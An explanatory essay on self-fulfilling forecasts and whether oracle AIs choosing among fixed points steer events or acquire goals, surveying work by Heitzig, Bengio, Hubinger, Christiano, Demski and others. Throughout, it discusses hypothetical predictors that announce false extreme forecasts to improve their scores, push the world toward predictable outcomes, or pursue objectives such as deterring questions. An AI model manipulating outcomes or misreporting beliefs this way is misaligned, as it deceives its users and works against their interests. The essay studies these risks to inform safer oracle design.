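# Does choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts give a predictor dangerous goals?

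## How a forecast can have several right answers

A forecast can change the event it describes. When a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the run. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier. The bank forecast helps make itself true, and the traffic forecast helps make itself false. Researchers now call both forecasts *performative*, meaning that announcing them changes the probability of the events they describe. Forecasts of prices and elections are usually performative, at least a little, while forecasts of eclipses are not.

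The subject matters in AI safety because one proposal for making advanced AI less dangerous is to build an oracle, a system that answers people's questions with probabilities and takes no actions of its own. The hope is that such a system will not develop the drives that could make a goal-directed machine dangerous. But an oracle that people listen to will often make performative forecasts, and some questions about performative events have more than one right answer. The oracle has to announce one of them, and the one it announces comes true. Researchers disagree about whether this already amounts to acting on the world, and about whether a system that does it is on the way to having goals of its own.

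### The founder and her investors

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. A high number brings in money and makes everyone work harder, and a low one does the opposite. In this example, announcing 0.1 makes her chance of success 0.1, and the same is true of 0.8 and 0.9, so all three answers are correct.

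The *reaction function*, written g, describes this situation. For an announced probability p, g(p) is the probability that the event then has. If nobody pays attention to the forecast, g is constant and that constant is the only correct answer. For a performative forecast g varies with p. An announced p for which g(p) = p is a *fixed point*, which is the mathematical term for a self-fulfilling forecast. Heitzig gives the founder a function that simplifies to

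g(p) = p − (25/36) · (p − 0.1) · (p − 0.8) · (p − 0.9) · (3p + 1)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so the announced number and the resulting number agree at those three values. They differ everywhere else between 0 and 1. The function stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so the startup has a one-in-twenty chance of success even if the oracle announces certain failure, and a one-in-twenty chance of failure even if it announces certain success.

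Heitzig sets the founder's chance at 0.4 if the oracle stays silent. But the oracle can't accurately announce 0.4, because once the investors read that forecast, her chance falls to g(0.4), which is about 0.31. If the oracle corrects itself and announces 0.31, her chance falls to 0.23. Further corrections give 0.17 and 0.14, and the sequence converges to 0.1.

A fixed point that attracts nearby announcements in this way is *stable*. This happens where the slope of g is between 0 and 1, because an announcement that is slightly off then produces a probability closer to the fixed point, and repeated correction closes the gap. The slope is about 0.49 at 0.1 and about 0.79 at 0.9, so both are stable. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so each correction makes a small error about a sixth larger. Although 0.8 is a correct forecast, an oracle that starts at 0.79 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts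 at 0.81 climbs to 0.9.

So the founder's question has two robust answers, one predicting failure and the other success, and a fragile answer between them. The predictor's *selection rule* is whatever determines which fixed point it announces. A programmer may have specified the rule, such as "announce the lowest", or it may be a habit left by training. It may even depend on where a computation happens to start. With repeated correction, a first guess of 0.4 ends in failure for the founder and a first guess of 0.85 ends in success.

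### Why the score does not settle the matter

Developers grade forecasters with scores, and one might expect the score to single out the best of the three answers. A *proper score* is one that a forecaster maximises by reporting its true belief, provided the report cannot affect the event. The quadratic score, or Brier score, is a standard example. A forecaster who announces p suffers a loss of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If the event has probability q, the expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

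q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and a forecaster with no influence over the event cannot change it. The term (p − q)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero when p equals q, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score also rewards honest reporting. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

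When the announcement affects the event, q becomes g(p), so both terms depend on what the forecaster announces. At a fixed point the error term is zero and the expected loss is p(1 − p). In the founder's case, that is 0.09 at 0.1, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.9. The fragile answer, 0.8, does worst because an event with that probability is harder to predict than one with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. The two stable answers tie, so the Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to announce that the startup will probably succeed rather than fail, though the founder would care a great deal.

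The two fixed points tie because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from one half. If the upper one were 0.95, its loss would be 0.0475 and the forecast of success would score better. If the lower one were 0.05 and the upper one stayed at 0.9, the forecast of failure would score better. The score depends only on how close the outcome is to certain, and the founder's interests don't affect it.

### Reporting a belief and maximising a score

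A predictor that reports what it believes will announce a probability p only if p is still its estimate after accounting for the effect of the announcement. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make this a consistency condition on what their proposed system may release. They add that several numbers may meet the condition, or none. In the founder's case, three numbers meet it.

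A *score-maximising predictor* picks its forecast for the score it will get, counting the forecast's own effect on the event. It might seem that such a predictor would also announce a fixed point, since the error term is zero there. With Heitzig's function it does not:

| Announced p | Resulting probability g(p) | Expected Brier loss | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | not a fixed point |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | stable fixed point |
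| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 | not a fixed point |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | unstable fixed point |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | stable fixed point |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | not a fixed point |

The predictor scores best by announcing that the startup is certain to fail or certain to succeed. Both announcements are false, and the predictor could know it. The error adds a small penalty of 0.0025, but the extreme announcement also pushes the startup's chance of success to 0.05 or 0.95, which makes the result easier to predict and improves the score overall.

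Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score (one under which any misreport lowers the expected score if the forecast cannot affect the outcome), there is a reaction function with a single fixed point for which some other announcement scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reaction functions vary, they also show that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 1. In simulations of the quadratic score on 948 randomly drawn linear reaction functions with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the announced and true probability distributions averaged 0.10. They acknowledge that this is a toy setting, and real audiences do not react linearly. The proofs matter more here, because they show that a score that guarantees honest forecasts of eclipses does not guarantee them for startups, whose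 success can depend on the forecast.

In the founder's case, a predictor that reports its beliefs faces a tie between 0.1 and 0.9, and one that maximises its score faces a tie between 0 and 1. Either way, something other than the score has to break the tie. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever breaks it, and he proposes that the oracle announce a set of values instead of one number.

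How long the scoring runs also matters. An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which a predictor's score is added up. For the founder's oracle, an episode may be a single forecast, scored once the startup succeeds or fails. Suppose instead that the developers added up the losses from fifty forecasts about the same founder over a year. An oracle could then lower its total loss by making an announcement in January that increased its loss that month but made her easier to predict from February onwards. A *myopic* predictor optimises only its score in the current episode. If each episode were a single forecast, it would gain nothing from such an announcement, because later losses wouldn't count towards its January score.

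### The problem before AI

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins the history of this problem with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics could not make forecasting the economy possible, because any forecast with authority and reach would itself move the economy. The sociologist Robert Merton took up the subject in 1948. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern formally. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog. Both papers showed that a correct public prediction exists whenever the reaction function is continuous.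 This is because an unbroken curve that runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge without leaving the square must touch the diagonal, and each point where it touches is a fixed point.

If the curve can jump, it can skip over the diagonal and leave no correct answer. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole exchange economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react. He also showed that such forecasts may be of little use, because they can match the outcomes they produce perfectly on average and still explain none of the variation between cases. Most of this work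 asks whether a correct public forecast exists and how to find one, whereas the founder's problem is that she has three to choose from.

### Having a goal and steering events

Both sides of the dispute accept that an oracle may have to announce one of several self-fulfilling numbers. Those who think the danger is overstated make three claims. First, the choice doesn't give the predictor a *long-horizon objective*, a stable preference over outcomes beyond the present episode. Second, it doesn't create a drive to gather resources. Money, computing power and continued operation are *instrumental goals*, things an agent seeks because they help with almost any objective, and they argue that a predictor without a lasting objective has no use for them. Third, the predictor cannot plan across episodes, for instance by announcing something today to set up a better position next month.

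Bengio and colleagues designed their Scientist AI to make all three claims true. A trained network, the Predictor, estimates probabilities. Explicit code around it, the Scaffold, decides what to release and chooses among fixed points by criteria that people can audit. The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next. It is trained on a fixed dataset, and no training signal rewards it for the effects of its released forecasts, a property they call consequence-invariance. They argue that performative forecasts require care in choosing what to release but do not by themselves give the Predictor a reason to pursue hidden goals.

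All three claims are about what the predictor wants or can plan, but a system can change the world in a consistent direction without wanting or planning anything. A predictor *steers* events, as the word is used here, if its forecasts make one kind of outcome reliably more likely, from many starting points, than it would be without them. Of a thousand founders like Heitzig's, about 400 succeed if the oracle stays silent. About 100 succeed if it follows the rule "announce the lowest fixed point", and about 900 if the rule is "announce the highest". The two rules would still give about 100 and 900 if the founders' chances under silence had been 0.3 or 0.7, since in this model g alone determines what an announcement does. A single line of code can implement either rule. That line has no preference about startups, no use for money and no memory of the last founder, so it satisfies all three claims,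 but it still changes whether hundreds of companies succeed.

Conversely, a predictor might consistently want startups to fail but be unable to act on that wish, if every question had exactly one fixed point and the predictor could release no other forecast.

Bengio and colleagues concede that intention is hard to establish directly, and propose to recognise it by its effects. If a system reliably produces an outcome that would be extremely unlikely unless the system aimed at it, the system is probably aiming at it. The rule "announce the lowest" shows no intention by this test, because startups often fail anyway. The test suits the harms that Bengio and colleagues set out to exclude, which require many coordinated errors, but it doesn't cover the three hundred founders who would have succeeded if the oracle had made no forecast.

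## The view that choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts is already optimisation

Some researchers think that a predictor is already optimising the world if its choice of forecast determines which of several futures happens, and that honesty doesn't prevent this. An early version of the idea appears in Demski's (2019) short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a company whose machine answers questions about the future and learns by reducing its prediction error. An intern points out that several answers to a question may each come true once the machine gives them, so the machine will have to pick one somehow. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs towards what it has seen happen, which is different from scheming for a good score, and that this process may never settle on a self-fulfilling answer. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market,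 where a trader can have a reason to cause the event he has bet on. Demski didn't endorse any of the characters' views, and he meant the ending partly to suggest that none of them had got it right. But later writers took up the intern's point that a perfectly honest predictor can still have room to choose a future.

### When the only accurate forecast is a bad one

Stuart Armstrong asked how bad such a future could be. In *Predicting perverse donors* he imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and is willing to give up to £2 million. The donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. Neither result depends on the original £1 million or on the size of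 the adjustment, so subtracting a penny leads to the same £0 as subtracting £100. If the donor who subtracts is also a regulator who can impose fines, the only accurate prediction is the largest possible fine.

This charity has only one correct forecast, whereas Heitzig's founder had three, so the predictor has no choice to make. Requiring accuracy is enough to produce the bad outcome. Every forecast short of the end of the range shifts the result slightly past it in the same direction, so only the forecast at the end can be correct.

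Armstrong doubts that real donors behave like this, because people usually deliberate for a long time before donating and can't give more money than they have. He thinks self-fulfilling forecasts do occur, notably in politics, but mostly where events could easily have gone either way and the forecast has a small influence. He expects larger effects when people learn from a forecast about an option they hadn't considered. Suppose the owner of a firm that makes 100,000 a year asks a capable AI to forecast next year's profit. If it answers zero, the owner may conclude that some disaster is coming and close the firm, which makes the forecast true. If it answers ten million, the owner may look for the one gamble among the firm's projects that could earn so much, put all the money into it, and so make it succeed. In his most exotic example, the AI forecasts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The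 digits spell "SUPERINT" when split into numbers and converted to letters, which hints that the owner should build a superintelligence that would then produce exactly that profit.

Armstrong accepts that a predictor with a long record of ordinary stock forecasts is unlikely to find anything so strange, but he fears it would get there gradually. People change their behaviour a little in response to ordinary forecasts, so a predictor that learns which of these are most self-fulfilling will gain experience in influencing people. This can happen only if the predictor keeps learning from events that its own forecasts have changed. Bengio and colleagues designed consequence-invariant training to prevent that kind of feedback.

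### The argument from a model that knows people will read it

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues make the fullest case for the worry in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), although they support predictive AI. They treat large language models as predictors of a world seen through a "camera", the process that gathers text from the internet. They think careful prompting of such models is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of AI. They also assume the predictor is myopic. They still list self-fulfilling prophecies among the major challenges.

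The argument starts from the fact that people will read the forecasts. A model that predicts the future well has to predict a future in which people consult predictors, including the model itself. Its output can affect that future directly, through its readers, or indirectly, through other AI systems that anticipate what it will announce. There is some experimental evidence that people adapt to an AI's forecasts. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a study in which 201 people repeatedly made a choice that an AI was predicting. The AI's prediction policy never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants' behaviour moved towards its predictions. The shift was modest and occurred in a laboratory game, but it happened while the participants' own estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed flat.

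It is less clear whether the model will take its own influence into account. Hubinger and colleagues argue that historical training data leave this open. Training gave the model no reason to allow for its influence, because its forecasts never affected those data, and no reason to ignore it, because the data contain no case in which its forecast should have changed the outcome but didn't. The data do include examples of people, and probably earlier models, reasoning about how a prediction will change what it predicts. A model could learn that style of reasoning and apply it to itself.

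A model that accounts for its forecast's effect on the world runs into a loop, because the forecast also depends on the world. It might avoid the loop by assuming some distribution over its likely forecasts, which Hubinger and colleagues find worrying mainly because nobody knows what it would assume. It might instead search for a fixed point, a forecast that remains true once announced, and it may find several. If the model maximises accuracy, it has an incentive to announce one that leads to a stable and nearly certain outcome, because that allows the best individual prediction. It may also prefer a forecast that is only close to a fixed point, as the score-maximising predictor in the founder's case did when it announced 0 or 1. Either way, they argue, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

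Hubinger and colleagues' main example is a model trained on past share prices and news, then asked for a stock's price one year ahead. Its users trade on the answer, and the model takes this into account. If it forecasts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. A forecast of a rise could come true in the same way. If the model forecasts the fall, it has selected an outcome nobody asked for, and the researchers describe this as "optimizing over the world in a way that does not directly benefit us".

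Another part of the argument is that the most predictable worlds are generally not good ones, since live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. This is the most alarming part of the argument and the least secure. A myopic model scored on one share price gains only from making that price predictable. Shares are easy to forecast when a company is bankrupt, but also when a buyer has agreed to take it over for a fixed sum in cash. For predictable prices to lead to dead humans, the model's questions would have to cover much more of the world, or its readers would have to go along with much more.

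### Why the obvious remedies disappoint them

Hudson and Treutlein argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that telling a predictor to announce whichever self-fulfilling forecast is best for people brings back the problem that oracles were supposed to avoid. The developers would have to specify what is good for humanity precisely enough for a machine to aim at it, just as they would for an AI that acts directly. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a developer who rewards forecasts for leading to good outcomes has built an agent and might as well not use a predictor.

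One could instead ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer, since an unread forecast can't fulfil itself. Hudson and Treutlein think this fails once there is more than one predictor. In their example, OpenAI and DeepMind each have one, and both predictors forecast semiconductor prices. Each forecasts what will happen if people read the other's forecast but not its own. If the first predictor's forecast would not hold up once people had read it, the second changes its own forecast, and the first then responds to that change. The two can settle only on a self-fulfilling forecast, which the design was meant to prevent.

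People might refuse to go along with a bad forecast. If an oracle predicts that a policy will end in famine, a government that believes the forecast won't adopt the policy, so the forecast won't come true. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this would filter out some bad futures, but they think a forecast could come true only if the future it describes looks good to the people reading it. A model searching for predictable futures would then tend to find ones that look good, whether or not they are. People are poor judges of distant futures, which are likely to be complex and unlike anything they know.

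Some forecasts would also come true even if everyone disliked them. In the stock case, all the shareholders would prefer the price to rise. But once they hear that it will fall, each does better by selling at once, and their combined sales cause the fall. To prevent it, they would all have to agree not to sell.

Hudson and Treutlein are less pessimistic about futures that only look good. They note that a forecast has to look good enough for people to go along with it, but that there may be nothing to gain from making it look better than that. A search that stops at "good enough" selects much less strongly for appearance than a search for the most attractive future, so there is less reason to expect a large gap between how the future looks and how it turns out. But they assume that people either go along with a forecast or don't. If a more attractive forecast made people work harder to bring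 it about, and so made the outcome more certain, a score-maximising predictor would still gain from making it more attractive.

### Unchosen, biased or pursued

The phrase "optimising over the world" mixes three different claims. The first is that the forecast brings about an outcome no human chose. The second is that a predictor's forecasts, over many questions, lead systematically towards one kind of outcome. The third and strongest is that the predictor pursues that kind of outcome as a goal. Each claim needs premises that the one before it does not.

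For an outcome to be unchosen, people must react to forecasts strongly enough that more than one could come true, and the predictor must announce one of these without any human having decided which. This can happen even if the predictor has no goals and doesn't reason about its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI trained on historical data that tries to match its forecast to its model of the world while the model keeps updating on the forecast. This process can settle only at a fixed point, and which one it reaches depends on where it started and the details of the procedure. A market could then fall because of a starting value that nobody thought about. Heitzig still considers the selection an act, because the oracle decides something about the founder's world on grounds that her question didn't supply.

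In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a non-agentic system, the Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents. They acknowledge that when several forecasts would each come true once made, even a system that only predicts is in effect free to choose among them. They say that some of their warnings about agents could therefore, in principle, apply to their own design, and they look for ways to reduce the risk.

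Outcomes are biased only if the selection rule also consistently favours some feature of them. This is steering, and the rule "announce the lowest fixed point" did it without any goal. Maximising a score would also be such a rule. Hudson and Treutlein describe an event with two self-fulfilling forecasts, 80% and 30%. A predictor that maximises its expected score announces 80%, because the outcome is then less uncertain (the Brier loss is 0.16, against 0.21 for 30%). A predictor that only reports its estimates truthfully could announce either, so it needs some other tiebreaker, which may or may not lean consistently in one direction. The claim of bias towards predictable outcomes therefore depends heavily on whether real predictors maximise their scores. Hubinger and colleagues call this plausible but do not assume that it is generally true, and they think a predictor maximising some other,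 unknown measure would be more dangerous still.

To pursue an outcome as a goal, a predictor has to recognise its influence and choose its forecasts because of what they bring about. A myopic score-maximiser does this in a narrow sense, since it aims for a good result on the current question. The hidden plans and resource gathering that people fear would require a long-horizon objective that carries over from one question to the next. Hudson and Treutlein describe two such objectives that would fit historical training data as well as myopia does. A predictor that wanted the most total accuracy would try to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that wanted the least total error would try to stop people asking it anything. They think training is more likely to produce a myopic predictor, but they know of no way to guarantee or test for myopia. They also think myopia may come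 close to making an oracle safe, depending on how dangerous it is for the oracle to optimise over fixed points within a single question.

Heitzig worries that a capable system could exploit its own rule for selecting forecasts, which suggests how an unchosen outcome could become one the system pursues. Drawing on 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues on hidden incentives, he says the system might come to prefer worlds that are easier to predict. He considers this a plausible way for hidden goals to develop but doesn't prove that it will happen. Being able to choose among forecasts gives a system the opportunity to act on such a preference, but something in its training would still have to produce the preference.

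Most later replies dispute the claim that the predictor pursues a goal, as Bengio and colleagues did in 2026 when they argued for consequence-invariant training. If they are right, the Predictor would not be trying to make the market fall. But its honest estimates could still support a forecast of either a fall or a rise, and the Scaffold's rule for choosing between them would then determine whether the market fell or rose.

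## The reply that ordinary training does not reward a forecast's effects

In 2019, before Demski published his story, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that ordinary training does not reward a predictor for the effects of its forecasts. He was commenting on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. In the same comments, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, worried that an oracle answering several linked questions might shape one answer to make the next question easier.

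Christiano objected to this way of reasoning, in which people ask which behaviour earns a high score and then assume that a trained model would behave that way. He wanted them to ask instead whether training would find a model with that behaviour, which he called reasoning from selection. His example of the mistake was the reassuring argument that a model won't manipulate people because manipulation doesn't improve its score. His objection therefore applies to arguments that oracles are safe as well as to arguments that they are dangerous.

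He then said that developers normally collect data, often while people are already using the model, and look for the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that would have predicted those data best. They don't look for the parameters that would predict best once people start acting on the forecasts.

### Fitting outcomes that have already happened

Suppose a developer announces 0.4 to a thousand founders like Heitzig's, and 308 of them succeed, as the reaction function implies. The developer then looks for a better forecast by comparing the Brier loss of several candidates on those thousand outcomes:

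| Candidate forecast | Loss on the outcomes already gathered | Loss if announced to the next thousand founders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The developer chooses 0.31 because it has the lowest loss on the outcomes already gathered, but it would do worse than any other candidate on the next thousand founders. A forecast of 0.9 fits the gathered outcomes badly because they come from founders whose investors heard 0.4, though announcing 0.9 would have made it true. Christiano made the general point that training evaluates each setting of the parameters on events that other settings helped to produce. To find the losses in the last column, the developer would have to announce each candidate to a fresh group of founders, which ordinary training does not do.

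Dai asked whether this ignored regularisers, the penalties that developers add to training to favour simpler models. Christiano thought they made little difference, because training with such a penalty is much like searching a smaller set of models. He conceded that a model that reinforced its own internal trial and error might come closer to what Armstrong feared.

In some current training, forecasts cannot change the outcomes. The agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) are language models that answer replayed questions as if an earlier date were today, and they earn a proper score for their probabilities. An agent's forecast of a past election cannot change the votes. The reaction function is therefore flat, and a candidate forecast's loss on the recorded outcomes is the loss it would have had if someone had announced it. Even trial-and-error learning could not reward an agent for influencing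 such an event. Bengio and colleagues make the same idea a formal requirement of their Predictor's training, the consequence-invariance described earlier.

### Where retraining settles

The founder's developer doesn't have that protection, because each new batch of outcomes reflects the last announcement. Retraining therefore repeats the oracle's self-correction one batch at a time, so a first forecast of 0.4 falls to 0.1 and one of 0.85 rises to 0.9. The starting forecast determines whether the result is a world of successful startups or a world of failed ones, and neither the developer nor the training code compares the two.

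Researchers call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the developer picks the forecast that scores best against the outcomes the last forecast produced. If the last forecast p produced outcomes with probability g(p) and the score is strictly proper, the best forecast is g(p). Oesterheld and colleagues credit Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with showing that such procedures converge, under certain conditions, to "performatively stable" predictions, which are optimal for the outcomes they cause. For probability forecasts under a strictly proper score, these are exactly the fixed points of g, where g(p) = p.

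Developers more often adjust a model gradually, by gradient descent. They calculate how the loss would change if a parameter moved slightly, and move it in the direction that lowers the loss. The founder example shows what this calculation leaves out. The expected Brier loss is

L(p) = g(p) · (1 − p)² + (1 − g(p)) · p²

and its rate of change is

L′(p) = 2 · (p − g(p)) + g′(p) · (1 − 2p)

The term 2 · (p − g(p)) measures error and is zero at a fixed point. The term g′(p) · (1 − 2p) measures influence, or how a small change in the forecast would alter the loss by changing the founder's chances. In ordinary training, the code treats the recorded success or failure as a constant, so the influence term never enters the calculation. Programmers can also exclude such a term deliberately with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction that makes the software treat a quantity as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues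 show that a model updated on actual outcomes follows, on average, the same path as a model trained with a stop-gradient on g.

Without the influence term, training can stop at 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, since the error term is zero at all three. With the influence term, which is about 0.40 at 0.1 and −0.64 at 0.9, gradient descent would push the forecast from 0.1 down towards 0, or from 0.9 up towards 1. Announcements of 0 and 1 are both false, but a score-maximising predictor prefers them. The influence term therefore accounts for the whole difference between a predictor that ends on a true forecast and one that exaggerates to make the founder more predictable.

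A stop-gradient doesn't determine which fixed point training reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that small gradient steps converge to a nearby fixed point if the reaction function is flat enough there, which for the Brier score means a slope between −1 and 1. The founder's two stable fixed points meet this condition and the unstable one does not, so the starting point again determines whether training reaches 0.1 or 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues think that a model trained this way could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't optimise its choice of fixed point for any goal.

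They reach a similar result for *no-regret learning*, which compares a forecaster with a better-informed rival on the same events. The rival doesn't know the outcome, but it knows the announced forecast p and therefore the resulting probability g(p), which is its best forecast. If the scores stay within certain bounds, the forecaster's average shortfall against this rival goes to zero if and only if its average prediction error does. A forecaster that always told founders 0.1 would have no regret, since the rival would also say 0.1. A forecaster that occasionally switched between 0.1 and 0.9 could also satisfy the condition.

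The result depends on grading the rival on events that the forecaster's announcement produced. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) used a different definition, under which the rival's forecasts change events too. A rival could then announce 1 to every founder and lose 0.05 each time, compared with 0.09 for the forecaster that said 0.1. A learner that avoided regret in this sense would end up making the announcements that maximise its score. So two developers could both say they use no-regret learning and get predictors with very different incentives.

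### When retraining never settles

Retraining can also fail to reach a fixed point even when one exists. Demski's mathematician had raised this possibility, and the navigation service from the start shows how it happens. Suppose the service forecasts the chance of a jam on a road, and drivers react strongly to the forecast. For every point the forecast is above 0.5, the true chance is two points below 0.5, and for every point it is below, the true chance is two points above. The chance always stays between 0.1 and 0.9. The only correct forecast is 0.5. If the service starts at 0.6, the chance of a jam falls to 0.3. The service retrains and announces 0.3, more drivers take the road, and the chance rises to 0.9. From then on the forecast alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 and is wrong by 0.8 each time.

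If the service moved its forecast only a fifth of the way towards each observed result, the forecast would go from 0.6 to 0.54, then to 0.52, and approach 0.5. The drivers and the correct answer are the same in both versions. So whether a predictor reaches a self-fulfilling forecast can depend on how fast it learns, a setting that developers usually choose for other reasons.

Chance can move a forecast that seemed settled. Suppose the founders' developer has reached a forecast of 0.9 but retrains each time on only the latest twenty founders. On average eighteen succeed, but in about 4% of batches fifteen or fewer do. The next forecast is then 0.75 or lower, which is below the unstable point at 0.8, and further retraining tends to lower it to 0.1. Returning to 0.9 would take a very unlikely run of good batches. With a thousand founders in each batch, a fall from 0.9 to below 0.8 would almost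 never happen.

Economists have studied the same problem with many forecasters. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), a review from a physicist's point of view, describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which many agents trade on a signal whose probability depends on their average opinion. The agents learn from outcomes, gradually forget the past, and sometimes make mistakes or are replaced by newcomers with random beliefs. Their average opinion appears to settle at a fixed point, but sudden reversals keep occurring, and the agents never stop disagreeing. Longer memories make reversals exponentially rarer. A single trained network need not behave like these traders, but it too keeps responding to outcomes that its own beliefs have changed, and its forecast may shift even after it has settled.

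### Whether settling is harmless

Christiano accepted that the normal procedure converges to a fixed point, but asked why that would be bad. He wanted to use machine learning for useful work "without introducing powerful optimization working at cross-purposes to humans". Retraining on past outcomes does not introduce such optimization, because it does not search for a future in which startups fail.

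The founders may still fail, even from a natural starting point. A model trained on startups from before the oracle existed would learn that 40% of them succeed. It would announce 0.4 and retraining would take it to 0.1, so founders would fare as badly as under the rule "announce the lowest fixed point", although the developer would have done nothing unusual. Even if the first forecast were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it would start below 0.8 and end at 0.1 four times out of five. Christiano's reply addresses the fear that the predictor is working against people, but not the complaint that an accidental feature of the reaction function has determined what happens to the founders.

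Demski went further and argued that repeated use could reach an optimised fixed point even though nobody searched for one. For example, someone might often ask the predictor what he is going to do, and tend to do what it forecasts when he can see how. At first it forecasts his behaviour as it would anyone's, but hearing the forecasts makes him a little more regular. The predictor learns the new pattern, especially the forecasts that worked well as suggestions, and he becomes more regular still. Demski concluded that the predictor and the person together carry out an optimisation that neither is attempting.

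A toy model from the online discussion of his story shows how this can happen. A predictor announces either A or B, choosing at random in proportion to how often it expects each. When it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it announces B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that its announcements make no difference and simply learns how often each outcome occurs. If it announces B in a share q of rounds, B happens in a share

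q + 0.01 · (1 − q)

which is larger than q unless q is already 1. The learned frequency of B therefore keeps rising. If the predictor began with an even split and the developer retrained it after each large batch, its share of A announcements would drop below 1% after about 390 retrainings. Every other starting point leads to the same place.

In the founder example, the starting forecast determined the outcome, but in the toy model the more self-fulfilling answer always wins. B would win even if it were much worse than A for everyone involved and people followed forecasts of B only one percentage point more reliably. This happens even though training never rewarded the predictor for influencing anyone. The model assumes that the predictor announces a sampled outcome, as language models do when they write text. A predictor that announced probabilities could behave differently. In practice,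 the size of the effect would depend on how often developers retrain on data that their own models have shaped.

Demski added that a predictor able to anticipate this process, even partly, would skip some of the steps and announce something nearer the end point. Convergence would then happen inside the predictor's computation instead of over months of use. He didn't think this was a proper search for fixed points, since it would give much weaker guarantees of finding one. But it could happen in a model that was trained once and never updated, and Christiano's argument concerns only the updates.

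### A predictor that does not model itself

John Maxwell doubted that a predictor would anticipate itself in this way. In October 2019 he offered $100 to the first person who could explain clearly what might go wrong with a predictor that lacked self-awareness, which he called a dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from the physical world. A machine-learning system handles data about itself like any other data. Its model of the world might include a machine that answers people's questions, just as it includes banks and weather, without linking that machine to its own next output.

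Maxwell contrasted this with a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares will still be overpriced in a month and plans to say so in a column. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, which would make it false. He drops it and looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell argued that ordinary prediction doesn't include this extra step, so a predictor wouldn't search for fixed points unless something had added it.

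Some critics replied that training would produce a model that in effect recognises itself. They argued that training favours simple models, and that a model that used the same machinery to forecast and to represent the forecaster would be simpler than one with two copies. Maxwell answered that training data usually contain nothing about the model being trained, and that a system can rely on machinery without recognising it as an object in the world. Neither side had evidence about what training produces. Maxwell's point about training data is weaker now, because language models train on a great deal of text about language models.

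Another critic pointed out that even a predictor's crude model of itself could be self-confirming. Suppose the predictor believes that the box on the desk, which is in fact the predictor itself, always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. To forecast the owner's precautions, the predictor needs to know what the box will say. It works out which answers would come true and which of those would make the owner rely most on paper, and so use the most paperclips. This gives the lowest self-fulfilling probability. That number is correct, so the predictor announces it, and its belief about the box turns out to be true. The example doesn't explain how the predictor would come to hold this belief, but it shows that accurate forecasting would not correct it.

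Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter and largely conceded the point. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), described several ways a predictor without self-awareness could still move towards a fixed point. In one, the predictor believes that some oracle, not necessarily itself, is always right. Suppose that it forecasts by drafting a story of the coming year and revising whatever seems implausible. In its draft about the founder, the oracle announces 0.4 and her chance falls to 0.31. That would make the oracle wrong, so the predictor changes the announcement to 0.31, and it keeps revising until the announcement reaches 0.1. Retraining took months to go through this sequence, but here it happens while the predictor drafts a single forecast.

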